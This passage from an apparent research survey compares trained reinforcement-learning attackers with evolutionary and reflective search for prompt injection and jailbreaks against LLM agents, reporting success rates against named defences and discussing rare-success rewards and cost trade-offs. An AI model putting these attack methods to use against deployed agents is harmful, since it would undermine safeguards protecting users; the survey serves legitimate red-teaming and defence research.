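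The mutator is probably a more serious handicap. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with its maximum reasoning budget, while Chen and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that served as the GRPO attacker. A very small model may work well as a GRPO attacker but badly as a mutator. Without any training, a mutator has to work out what was wrong with earlier attempts and write something better. A GRPO attacker only has to write varied endings, because the algorithm then makes the successful kinds more likely.

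Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger mutator probably helped the original search. They expect a stronger model would help GRPO too, which seems right, but they did not measure either effect.

They also hid the target's response from the search. In the original design, the mutator receives this response, which can show, for example, that the agent noticed the planted instruction and ignored it. Hiding the response makes sense for studying outside attackers, who usually can't see it. But a developer testing an agent can see everything it writes, so for that developer the comparison leaves out one of evolutionary search's main sources of information.

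Another difference is how much text the search could change. The GRPO attacker writes at most 30 tokens after a fixed handwritten opening, and the evolutionary search in this comparison also writes endings, whereas the original search wrote the whole planted message. A capable mutator can use that freedom to make up a reason for the agent to comply, which is hard to do in a short ending. When Gautam and colleagues tested an agent that rewrites attack programs, results improved each time they let the search change more, from numerical settings to a library of techniques and then to whole programs.

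Chen and colleagues did not tune the methods equally. They used different GRPO settings for different targets, and for random mutation they used the banking cases to choose the best of four mutation rates. Like Nasr and colleagues, they did not tune the evolutionary search. Tuning alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because random mutation's ASR on GPT-5-nano ranged only from 11.8 to 16.0 percent across the four rates, and evolution would have needed 33 more successes to match GRPO.

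Evolutionary search might find that many with a better mutator. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as mutator, the original search succeeded in 75 percent of 80 AgentDojo cases against GPT-5 Mini, a larger model from the same family as GPT-5-nano. Half of the successful cases took no more than 58 queries, compared with the 260 that Chen and colleagues allowed. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 80 cases exclude banking and the search could read the target's responses. Still, 13.9 percent is probably far below what evolutionary search can achieve on GPT-5-nano.

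### How did Nasr and colleagues use the two methods?

Nasr and colleagues used both a trained attacker and an evolutionary search in the same project, and each broke nearly every defence it was used on. But they don't report running both against the same defence, so we can't tell from their results which method is better.

Their trained attacker works in sessions of five rounds. In each round it sends a candidate to the defended target, sees the response and a score, reflects on them and tries again. The session's result is the best of the five scores. The program runs 32 sessions, or 160 attempts, for each test case, and GRPO updates the attacker by comparing the sessions. Training therefore rewards the attacker both for writing good first attempts and for using feedback well within a session. The attacker starts as a model without safety training and receives the section of the defence's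 paper that explains how the defence works.

Nasr and colleagues use an evolutionary search that gives Gemini 2.5 Pro both strong and randomly chosen attempts from the search's archive. They also tried a simpler version with a single pool instead of separate populations. It did worse in a few settings, but they doubt that the choice of evolutionary algorithm matters much.

The two methods also received different feedback. The trained attacker's score came mainly from perplexity, a measure of how improbable a given text is under the target model, which can show when an attack nearly succeeded. For harmful requests, the score also included a classifier's rating of the response. The evolutionary search used the response text and a critic's grade, without token probabilities. For defences that filter out suspicious text, it also used the filter's confidence.

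The table shows which method Nasr and colleagues used on each defence. The evolutionary results use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Trained attacker | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trained attacker | 100% |
| StruQ | Trained attacker | Every case tested |
| Data Sentinel | Trained attacker | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
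| Spotlighting | Evolutionary search | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign | Evolutionary search | 96% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Evolutionary search | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Evolutionary search | 94% |
| Protect AI | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| Model Armor | Evolutionary search | 90% |
| MELON | Evolutionary search | 89% |
| PIGuard | Evolutionary search | 71% |

All eight defences in the evolutionary group protect agents in AgentDojo, and the other four use different benchmarks. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence, and different members of the team ran the two methods. MetaSecAlign could have provided a direct comparison, since Nasr and colleagues' appendix describes a score for training an attacker against it, but they report only the evolutionary result.

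Chen and colleagues trained an attacker against MetaSecAlign that succeeded in 7 of 32 cases (21.9 percent), compared with 96 percent for evolutionary search. This ranking is the opposite of the one on GPT-5-nano, but neither is reliable. Chen and colleagues chose the 32 cases for their difficulty, and their attacker had a much smaller model and fewer queries than the evolutionary search and could not see the target's responses.

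The evolutionary search was less successful against GPT-5 Mini than against the other targets. Its attack success rate ranged from 47 to 81 percent, depending on the defence, and most of its runs stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. This fits the suggestion that evolution does worse on harder targets, even with a strong mutator. Nasr and colleagues did not train an attacker against GPT-5 Mini, so it is unknown whether one would have kept improving.

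### Training an agent to choose the mutations

An earlier system, RLbreaker, combined a learned policy with evolutionary search. Chen, Nie and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Learning to Inject*, described it in *When LLM Meets DRL* (2024). They took the mutators from GPTFuzzer, an evolutionary search that chooses among them at random, and trained a small neural network to choose instead.

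At each step, the network receives a numerical summary of the current jailbreak prompt and picks one of five changes: rephrase it, expand it, shorten it, combine it with another prompt, or write a similar one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is not trained further, makes the change. The reward measures how closely the target's response resembles an answer to the same question from a model without safety training. An attempt ends after five changes, or earlier if the reward is high enough. The program also stores prompts from training and later uses them as starting points for new questions.

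The table gives the ASR per question, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Target | RLbreaker | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 91.3% | 80.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 74.1% | 45.9% | 45.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.5% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 100% | 67.5% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.9% | – | 10.3% |

RLbreaker did best on every target, and the ratio of its ASR to that of the evolutionary methods was largest on Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the two hardest. The matched comparison on GPT-5-nano showed the same pattern. But the ranking depends on the judge. Under a simpler judge that looks for refusal phrases, RLbreaker's ASR on Vicuna 7B was 32.5 percent and AutoDAN's was 95.6 percent. Chen, Nie and colleagues attribute RLbreaker's low score to its prompts, which often make the target play two characters, one of whom refuses while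 the other answers.

Chen, Nie and colleagues checked two possible sources of unfairness in their comparison. One was that AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer normally stop when their own judges report a success, which may be before they have found anything that GPT-4 would accept. When both methods were allowed to continue on Llama 2 7B until GPT-4 reported a success, AutoDAN's success rate rose only to 48.4 percent and GPTFuzzer's to 46.9 percent.

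The other concern is that GPTFuzzer made its mutations with Llama 2 7B Chat, a weaker model than the GPT-3.5 Turbo used by RLbreaker. When RLbreaker used Llama 2 7B Chat as well, its results changed little, so the stronger model probably doesn't explain much of its lead. The small mutator could still be a reason for evolution's poor results on GPT-5-nano, because RLbreaker uses its language model only to carry out simple instructions, such as shortening a prompt, and not to work out what to try next.

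The most useful test replaced RLbreaker's trained network with random choices of mutation, and separately with choices made by a language model, Vicuna 13B. Both versions did clearly worse than RLbreaker, which is good evidence that learning which mutation to make can improve an evolutionary search. The size of the effect is less certain because these versions skipped training and may have lacked the prompts that RLbreaker stored during it.

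Chen, Nie and colleagues also tried to train a small language model, GPT-2, to write attacks one token at a time, but it never succeeded. Better pretrained models probably explain much of the later success of GRPO attackers, because they can write a plausible attack before any further training.

They also give a theoretical argument for their method, but it is much weaker than their experiments. They consider a grid in which one cell contains the answer, and show that guessing cells at random takes about three times as many visits as checking them in order, because the random guesser can return to cells it has already checked. An evolutionary search uses scores to decide where to look, but neither searcher in the example does.

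In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a small network learns which instructions to combine when asking a language model for attacks, and it does better than choosing the combinations at random.

### Can a stronger model make up for the lack of training?

In 2026, evolutionary search came closest to winning with PIMiner, a system that uses a frontier model and a memory instead of training. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent Against Agent* that untrained searches do worse than trained attackers mainly because they start from nothing on every test case. A trained attacker carries what it has learned from one case to the next.

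PIMiner stores this knowledge as text, without changing any model's weights. Its attacker, Claude Opus 4.7, makes up to ten attempts at a case and reads the results of earlier attempts before each new one. It also reads a summary of what worked on other cases with the same target, and up to three files from a strategy library. After each batch of cases, another copy of Claude Opus 4.7 updates the library by adding examples, creating files for new strategies, and recording where old ones failed. PIMiner is only loosely evolutionary, since it revises one line of attempts for each case instead of breeding a population, but its library is much like an archive.

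Wang and colleagues compare it with *PISmith* (2026), a trained attacker that builds on GRPO and adds ways to learn from rare successes. Throughout this table, a case counts as a success if any of ten attempts works.

| Benchmark | Target | Plain GRPO | PISmith | PIMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4.1-nano | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5-nano | 24% | 100% | 100% |
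| AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | – | 78% | 73% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-4.1-nano | – | 81% | 63% |
| AgentDojo | GPT-5-nano | – | 38% | 53% |

Both methods succeeded every time on InjecAgent, another set of prompt injection cases, so it can't show which is better. Its results do show that training doesn't guarantee an advantage over search. On GPT-5-nano, the best of three untrained searches without PIMiner's memory had a success rate of 18 percent, not much below plain GRPO's 24 percent. PISmith's improvements to GRPO made a much larger difference than switching from search to plain GRPO.

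On AgentDojo, PIMiner did better than PISmith on GPT-5-nano and worse on the other two targets. PISmith had trained a separate attacker for each target, while PIMiner had used only GPT-5-nano when building its library, so GPT-5-nano was the only target both systems had used beforehand. PIMiner's better result there is encouraging for search, but it rests on 30 cases, of which PIMiner succeeded in 16. Wang and colleagues also copied the PISmith figures from the PISmith paper, so the two systems were not tested on the same sample of cases. In addition, Claude Opus 4.7 is a very capable attacker.

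With the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as attackers, the memory raised the average ASR by 19.8 and 17.8 points over the same loop without the library or the summary. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to PAIR, an older search in which a language model repeatedly revises a single prompt. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker, PAIR's ASR against GPT-4o-mini rose from 14 to 52 percent. The evolutionary search in the matched comparison had no such memory and started again for every case, although GRPO also started again each time.

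In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI compared an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with GPT-5.5 without that training. Both attacked a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 mini, using the same program, which let them move between ten data-theft scenarios and carry lessons from one attempt to the next. The trained attacker did better on the harder tasks.

Evolutionary search has also produced strong results against other untrained methods. *AgenticRed* (2026) evolves whole red-teaming programs. Within six generations, it found one that beat the best programs in its starting archive on Llama 2 7B, though this result doesn't show how that program would compare with a trained attacker.

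### Is it the search or the model?

These studies are fairly good evidence that training helps a small attacker with a few hundred queries per case, at least when the attacker succeeds occasionally and can't see the target's responses. On easy targets, the choice of method makes little difference. The evidence that training is better than evolution in general is much weaker, because the matched comparison gave evolution a mutator that was probably too small.

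Training and a stronger starting model may partly substitute for each other. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, an untrained attacker with 7 billion parameters had an attack success rate (ASR) of 27.5 percent in conversations with GPT-4.1, and an untrained attacker with 14 billion had 59.1 percent. Both reached 90 percent after training with GRPO, so the larger model gained much less. But in single-message attacks, training added about 56 percentage points to both models' ASR, so a stronger starting model doesn't always gain less from training.

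*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found a smaller benefit on attack goals not used in training. Its best trained attacker had an average attack success rate of 37.8 percent, compared with 20.9 percent for the untrained model. Both studies compare trained attackers with untrained ones, so neither shows whether training beats evolutionary search.

A harder target doesn't always favour training either. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the reinforcement learning attackers PISmith and RL-Hammer directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Neither attacker succeeded in any of 560 test cases, even with ten attempts at each. The starting model never succeeded, so it never earned a reward to learn from. Attackers that trained on easier targets first reached success rates of 93.8 percent on Luna and 45.0 percent on Terra within ten attempts.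 Chen and colleagues' pattern of larger gains on harder targets can therefore hold only while the attacker gets some useful feedback.

Yin and colleagues did not run an evolutionary search, so their results don't show whether one would have found a first success where training could not. A search with a strong mutator might have, since the mutator can read the target's refusals and try something quite different, but a search with a weak one would probably have failed too.

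The most informative next experiment would repeat the matched comparison on GPT-5-nano with a much stronger model writing the attacks for both methods. If the small mutator was the main problem, evolution should improve far more than GRPO, and most of the 23-point gap should disappear. If GRPO kept most of its lead, that would be much better evidence that the training itself causes it. Running best-of-n sampling with the same strong model would also show how much either method adds beyond what the model can already do.

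## What happens when attacks almost never succeed?

When almost every attempt fails, both kinds of search lose the differences in score that they learn from. This is why the attackers that Yin and colleagues trained directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra never improved. A search can still make progress if it can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one, but every way of doing this assumes something about the target.

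### How often does a group of attempts teach nothing?

GRPO compares the attempts in a group with one another, so it learns nothing if they all get the same reward. With a yes-or-no judge and K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, this happens with probability

(1 − p)^K + p^K

The first term is the chance that every attempt fails, and the second is the chance that every attempt succeeds. The table uses groups of eight and a budget of 260 queries, as in the matched comparison on GPT-5-nano.

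| Success rate per attempt | Groups that teach nothing | Average number of useful groups | Chance of any success in 260 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 18 | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 92% | 2.5 | 93% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0.3 | 23% |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. At a success rate of 1 percent, the chance that a group of 64 provides no learning signal falls to 53 percent, but 260 queries allow only four groups of that size, of which about two will be useful. If the attacker has a penalty for drifting from its starting model, a group whose rewards are all equal can even undo some earlier learning, because only the penalty then changes the weights.

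An evolutionary search has the same problem. If every candidate scores zero, all are equally likely to become parents and to survive, so the pool changes at random. The two methods differ more after the first success. Evolutionary search can keep the successful prompt word for word and make all its next variants from it, while GRPO makes one small change to the attacker's weights and then discards the prompt.

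Often, though, the search ends at the first success, because the tester needs only one working attack for each case. A GRPO attacker that starts afresh on every case and gets only yes-or-no rewards learns nothing before that point, so it is just doing best-of-n sampling. Training can help such a tester only if the attacker keeps what it learns from one case to the next, or if the reward distinguishes between failures. The reward Chen and colleagues used varied among failures even without their critic, because it also depended on whether the agent finished the user's task.

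### How can a search rank failures?

The simplest remedy is a judge that grades attempts, such as the critic of Nasr and colleagues, which scores them from 1 to 10. This assumes that variants of a failed attempt scored 6 are more likely to succeed than variants of one scored 3. That is reasonable if the target gives partial answers, but less plausible if it either carries out an instruction or ignores it.

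Token probabilities can reveal differences that the target's text does not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. They found that many prompts that seem to fail have a small but positive elicitation probability. With token probabilities, a tester can distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance with a single query per prompt. Counting successes instead would take tens of thousands of queries.

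However, the single query measures the probability of only one exact response, and a target can usually express the same failure in many ways. Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of an important keyword at the point where it would appear. These probabilities were higher, but an attacker can exploit them only by writing the beginning of the target's response, which many services don't allow. Both measures also work only if the target returns its output probabilities.

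A third remedy is to compare failed attempts in pairs, as the critic in *Learning to Inject* does. The critic outputs 1 if it predicts that the new ending will work better than the best one so far and 0 if not, and the reward uses the probability it assigns to 1. Because the critic isn't shown the target's response, this approach assumes that one language model can predict from the text of two attacks which would work better against a different model. The critic helped considerably on GPT-5-nano, so its predictions must have been somewhat useful there.

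The tester can also start with an easier target. According to Chen and colleagues, the RL-Hammer attacker gets more frequent rewards by putting a weaker model into the target's environment. They object that an outside attacker rarely has the access to do this, though a developer does. The method works if the two models share weaknesses, as GPT-5.6-Luna and the easier targets that Yin and colleagues used evidently did.

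Attacks can transfer unpredictably between models. Chen and colleagues developed endings against GPT-5-nano and tried them on models that are easier to attack directly. With one fixed goal in banking tasks, the endings worked in 45 percent of trials on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a second test, with eight cases from several kinds of task, the rates were 48 and 56 percent, respectively. A stand-in model may therefore be useful for one goal and nearly useless for another.

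### When does partial credit mislead the search?

Extra rewards for near misses can draw a search away from real failures. Suppose a success earns 1 and a near miss earns 0.6. Every attack in style A is a near miss, while attacks in style B succeed 5 percent of the time and otherwise earn nothing. Style B is much better for the tester, since 260 attempts would almost certainly include a success, but its average reward is only 0.05, compared with 0.6 for style A.

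GRPO would favor style A, even in groups where style B succeeds. In a group with four attempts in each style and one success in style B, the mean reward is 0.425. Each attempt in style A is 0.175 above the mean, the success is 0.575 above it, and the three failures in style B are each 0.425 below it. These differences add up to +0.7 for style A and −0.7 for style B, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change their signs.

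An evolutionary search that ranks prompts by average score would have the same problem. The tester can prevent this by using a separate part of the archive to keep every prompt that has ever succeeded. With GRPO, the tester could cut the credit for a near miss below 0.05, but would need to know roughly how often the better style succeeds. Chen and colleagues reduce the weight on their critic as the search goes on, which helps only if real successes have begun to appear by then.

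Dividing by the standard deviation also lets small differences in critic scores influence the attacker as strongly as large ones. If eight failed attempts get scores between 0.50 and 0.52, the division makes their advantages as large as if the scores had ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Versions of GRPO without the division don't have this problem.

Before relying on a graded score, a tester can check it on an easier target, where attacks succeed often enough to show whether high-scoring failures lead to successes. This check is easy to run, but a score that works on the easier target may not work on the harder one.

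### Written feedback and GEPA

A written record of an attempt can show what went wrong, whereas a score only measures how well the attempt did. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that evolutionary search can use such records to beat reinforcement learning. Its method, Genetic-Pareto, improves the prompts in a system built on language models, such as one that answers questions by searching Wikipedia in two steps.

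GEPA keeps a pool of candidate systems that differ only in their prompts. It runs one of them on three training tasks and records the execution traces, including the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. The program that scores the answers also returns written comments. For the Wikipedia system, these list the relevant documents the search has not yet found.

A language model then reads the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the comments, and rewrites the prompt. If the new version does better on the same three tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a separate validation set. In the Wikipedia system, the prompt for the second search began as a single line. GEPA's final version includes advice to search for whatever is still missing rather than rephrase the original question. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is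 about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

To choose which prompt to build on, GEPA finds the candidates with the top score on at least one validation task and drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every task. It then picks one of the rest at random, favoring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt that solves a few unusual tasks can therefore stay in use even if its average score is poor.

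The table compares GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each benchmark, where a rollout is one run of the system on one task.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
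| PUPA (protecting private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA won on five of the six benchmarks with about a sixth as many rollouts on average. Agrawal and colleagues also report up to 35 times fewer rollouts, but that figure counts only the 678 rollouts before GEPA found its best prompt for IFBench. GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation. All the written feedback came from training rollouts, and GEPA needed between 79 and 737 of those to reach its best prompts.

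Both the written feedback and the varied pool seem to matter. On the first four benchmarks, GRPO averaged 51.1. A version that used written feedback but always revised the best candidate so far averaged 54.9, and the full method, which also keeps a varied pool, averaged 61.3.

GRPO may have been a weak baseline here. After 24,000 rollouts, it had gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench. Agrawal and colleagues tried several settings by hand and found a similar gap on HoVer when GRPO could change all the model's weights instead of a small added set. But they write that GRPO accumulated gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these are the same steps as the 500 in each training run, the weights changed only 25 times.

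### What did later work find about GEPA?

*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) suggests that GEPA's advantage comes largely from the written feedback, which a learned policy can use too. The researchers used GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten traces and write a better prompt. The model's prompts beat GEPA's on two of three benchmarks, although GEPA used the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to write its revisions. On the third, PlanBench, GEPA scored 0.508 and the trained model scored 0.466.

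The trained model needed far more data. Training used 12,800 prompts for each benchmark, and testing each prompt on ten questions takes about 128,000 calls to the model that answers them. Singhal and colleagues also removed training questions that the model answered equally well with good and bad prompts, since these gave no signal. On some benchmarks, this removed up to half of the data. A red teamer could drop unproductive cases in the same way, but would lose many of the hardest ones, which may matter most.

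GEPA does badly with very small budgets. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, gave it 250 calls, about as many as each attacker had in the matched comparison. It returned its starting prompt unchanged in 86 percent of 105 runs, because its first validation pass can use several hundred calls. Their own method also revises prompts after reading failed examples but has no separate validation stage, and it returned the starting prompt in only 13 percent of runs. The problem is therefore GEPA's validation, not the written feedback. A red teamer looking for a single success could skip most of this validation.

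Liu and colleagues also replaced the failed examples with a count of each type of failure, and scores fell by 8.8 points. This is good evidence that the details of a failure provide useful information beyond its category.

Reflection can also produce prompts that overfit the training tasks. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for an agent grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after a second. The prompt appeared to contain details of particular training tasks, which probably contributed to its poor transfer to new ones. Overfitting makes an attack less useful if a tester hopes to reuse it, but does no harm if the attack only has to work on a single case.

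Other researchers combine the two families. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates GEPA's revisions with GRPO training. *P^2O* (2026) evolves prompts that help a model solve hard problems, then trains it to do as well without them. In red teaming, an evolved prompt might similarly help an attacker achieve its first successes, so that its training groups no longer consist entirely of failed attempts. In *P^2O*, prompts written by a stronger model scored higher on hard problems, averaging 24.4 percent against 16.2 percent, but the trained model benefited less from them. The paper's explanation is that these prompts produced reasoning too far from what the trained model could yet do on its own.

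### Do GEPA's tasks resemble a search for failures?

Most of GEPA's benchmarks differ from red teaming in that success was common from the start. If every question had a 40 percent chance of success, only about 0.2 percent of groups of 12 would have equal results. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true figure would be higher, but GRPO clearly didn't lose for lack of successes. The results show that GEPA learned more from each attempt, but they don't show that it copes better when successes are rare.

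The second difference is that GEPA's feedback often relied on a known correct answer. The program that scored HotpotQA could list the missing documents because the benchmark records which ones are needed. No such list exists for an attack that hasn't been found yet. In red teaming, feedback can only describe what the target did, such as which part of a request triggered a refusal. If the target always gives the same short refusal, the feedback contains little more than the score.

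One of GEPA's experiments was closer to red teaming. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the reward and searched for an instruction that would make GPT-5 Mini do worse at mathematics without contradicting the task or omitting necessary information. GEPA found an instruction that added irrelevant facts and cut the share of correct answers on AIME 2025 from 76 to 10 percent. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

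This is a real failure, but a tester looking for weaknesses in the model's mathematics would have learned little from it. The experiment also had no GRPO attacker for comparison, and its score was the share of wrong answers, which was already 24 percent at the start. The experiment shows that reflective evolution can find failures when partial success is easy to measure. We still don't know how well it works when nearly every attempt gets the same refusal.

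### When does a learned distribution save samples?

Statisticians have long studied how to estimate the probability of events too rare to observe by ordinary sampling. Their methods also show when it pays to learn where to look. In importance sampling, the tester draws from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and then corrects for having done so. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, give the formula as

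P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x) / q(x)] × [1 if x causes the event, otherwise 0]

where p is the original distribution of inputs and q is the new one.

Suppose an attack can include any of 20 details and works only if it includes all of them. If p includes each detail with probability 0.5, the attack works about once in a million draws. If q includes each with probability 0.9, it works in 12 percent of draws. A thousand draws from q would give about 122 successes, each with a weight p(x)/q(x) of about 0.0000078. The estimated success rate under p would have a relative standard error of about 9 percent. Ordinary sampling from p would need about 145 million draws to be as precise.

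The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, learns q by drawing a batch of samples, keeping the best tenth or so, fitting a new distribution to those, and repeating. For independent bits, this is the same update as the UMDA, the algorithm that Lehre and Nguyen tested.

Suppose the score in the example is the number of details included. With 1,000 draws per round, the probability of each detail rises from 0.5 to about 0.69 and then 0.87. The third batch contains about 58 successes, so 3,000 draws are enough to find an attack that originally worked once in a million. With a yes-or-no score, the first batch would almost certainly contain only failures, and the method would have nothing to fit. Learning a distribution saves samples here because the score rises steadily towards success and a simple distribution can describe what successes have in common.

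A related method, multilevel splitting, works much like evolutionary search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a version that keeps a population of candidates, discards those below a threshold, copies the survivors and changes the copies at random. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The probability of the event is the product of the shares that pass each threshold. If a tenth pass each time, six thresholds reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Multilevel splitting also requires a graded score, because a yes-or-no score has no intermediate thresholds.

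Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling on small language models with one, two or four layers. They chose tokens that the models output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and allowed each method 65,536 model calls. They obtained the true probabilities from about 4.3 billion random inputs. Two kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than the alternatives, and ordinary sampling almost never produced one of these tokens.

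The method that treats the tokens in an input as independent did better on the smaller models, and the one that allows for dependencies between tokens did better on the larger ones. Both use gradients from inside the model, so an outside attacker couldn't run them. Like the first method, the cGA can't represent dependencies between tokens, because its frequencies are independent.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate p(x)/q(x), the ratio of a prompt's probability under the original distribution to its probability under the method. This gives learned policies a practical advantage, because a trained attacker and its starting model both assign a probability to any prompt. The tester can therefore estimate how often the starting model would succeed, even if none of its own attempts did. The probability that an evolutionary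 search would arrive at a particular prompt after many generations is usually impossible to calculate. The estimate from a trained attacker can still be poor if training has moved it far from its starting model, because a few prompts with very large weights may dominate the result.

Importance sampling also fails if the search never finds a success. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No practical search can find an input that gives a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. For such cases, they fit a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolate to rare outputs. This method did worse than importance sampling in their tests.

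Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to activations instead. On one-layer and four-layer models, their method did better than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but worse when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. Methods like these can show that a failure is possible, but they don't give the tester a prompt that causes it.

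### Can a tester forecast failures before finding any?

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability in a sample of prompts grows predictably with sample size. If p is this probability, −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the best of 100 prompts has a 0.01 percent chance of working and the best of 1,000 has a 0.1 percent chance. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, a ratio of 0.75. Applying this ratio again gives a forecast of 0.56 percent for the best of 10,000 prompts and about 2 percent for the best of 100,000.

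Jones and colleagues made forecasts by fitting this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a sample. They used samples of 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. When the behaviour was giving harmful information, 86 percent of these forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The forecasts are sensitive to luck because they rely on only ten values, and a small sample may contain none of the kinds of prompt that work best.

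They also used the forecasts to choose between two attacker models, a cheaper one that could write more prompts and a more expensive one that wrote better prompts. Across 223 combinations of budget, price and sample size, the forecast picked the better attacker 63 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always picking the attacker that was better more often. When the two attackers' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79 percent of the time.

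These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as earlier ones, so they apply to best-of-n sampling but not to an attacker whose weights change or a prompt pool that improves over time. Testers can use them mainly to estimate how well plain sampling would work before trying anything more elaborate.

Jones and colleagues warn that a search that optimises for failures can find ones too rare ever to occur in normal use, and can miss others because it looked at the wrong kind of input or got stuck. A very rare failure still matters if someone may look for it deliberately. For accidental failures, the probability that ordinary users will cause one is more informative than knowing that a search can find one.

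## When does training an attacker pay for itself?

A trained attacker needs a lot of compute up front but little for each task after that, while a search that starts afresh needs about the same amount every time. Training therefore saves compute overall only if the tester has enough tasks and the attacker's skill carries over to them.

Suppose training takes T queries once, and the trained attacker then sends a queries per new task. A fresh search sends b queries per task. Over N tasks, the first approach uses T + aN queries and the second uses bN, so they cost the same when

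N = T / (b − a)

For example, suppose T is 3,900, b is 260 and a is 10. Then N is 15.6, so training uses fewer queries in total once there are 16 tasks. The value of b is the budget per case in *Learning to Inject*, and the value of T is the budget Chen and colleagues gave a rival attacker, RL-Hammer. No one has run exactly this comparison.

### What does training really cost?

A full training run usually takes far more than 3,900 queries. For RL-Hammer, described in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 310 attack goals. The model made eight attempts per goal in each of 40 passes through the data, for a total of 99,200 attempts, and most of their attackers sent each attempt to two targets.

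The second target is easy to attack, so it provides early rewards that a well-defended model doesn't. An attacker trained first on an easy model failed when training continued on GPT-4o, so Wen and colleagues used both targets from the start and gave partial reward for beating only one. They also dropped the penalty for drifting from the starting model because it had slowed learning.

Chen and colleagues write that they followed the original procedure, using 114 banking tasks and 3,900 queries. If 3,900 is the total, that is about 34 queries per training task and 4 percent of the attempts in Wen and colleagues' procedure.

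*PISmith* provides measured query counts for both the trained attacker and the searches. Its attacker trained on 100 cases, making 15 attempts at each in each of 10 passes, or 15,000 queries in total. It then made 10 attempts at each of 1,700 test cases. The three searches it was compared with are PAIR, TAP (which arranges its revisions as a tree) and one that draws on a list of strategies. The table assumes 10 queries per task for every trained attacker. Its first row and last two rows are illustrative because they combine figures from different experiments.

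| Training run | Training queries | Search queries per task | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration above | 3,900 | 260 | 16 tasks |
| PISmith against strategy search | 15,000 | 114.2 | 144 tasks |
| PISmith against TAP | 15,000 | 48.3 | 392 tasks |
| PISmith against PAIR | 15,000 | 43.8 | 444 tasks |
| RL-Hammer's published recipe | 99,200 | 260 | 397 tasks |
| The same, counting both targets | 198,400 | 260 | 794 tasks |

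None of the three searches keeps an evolving population, so the break-even point against evolutionary search could be quite different. The value of a hardly matters, because even a trained attacker using only one query per task would need about 350 tasks to break even with PAIR.

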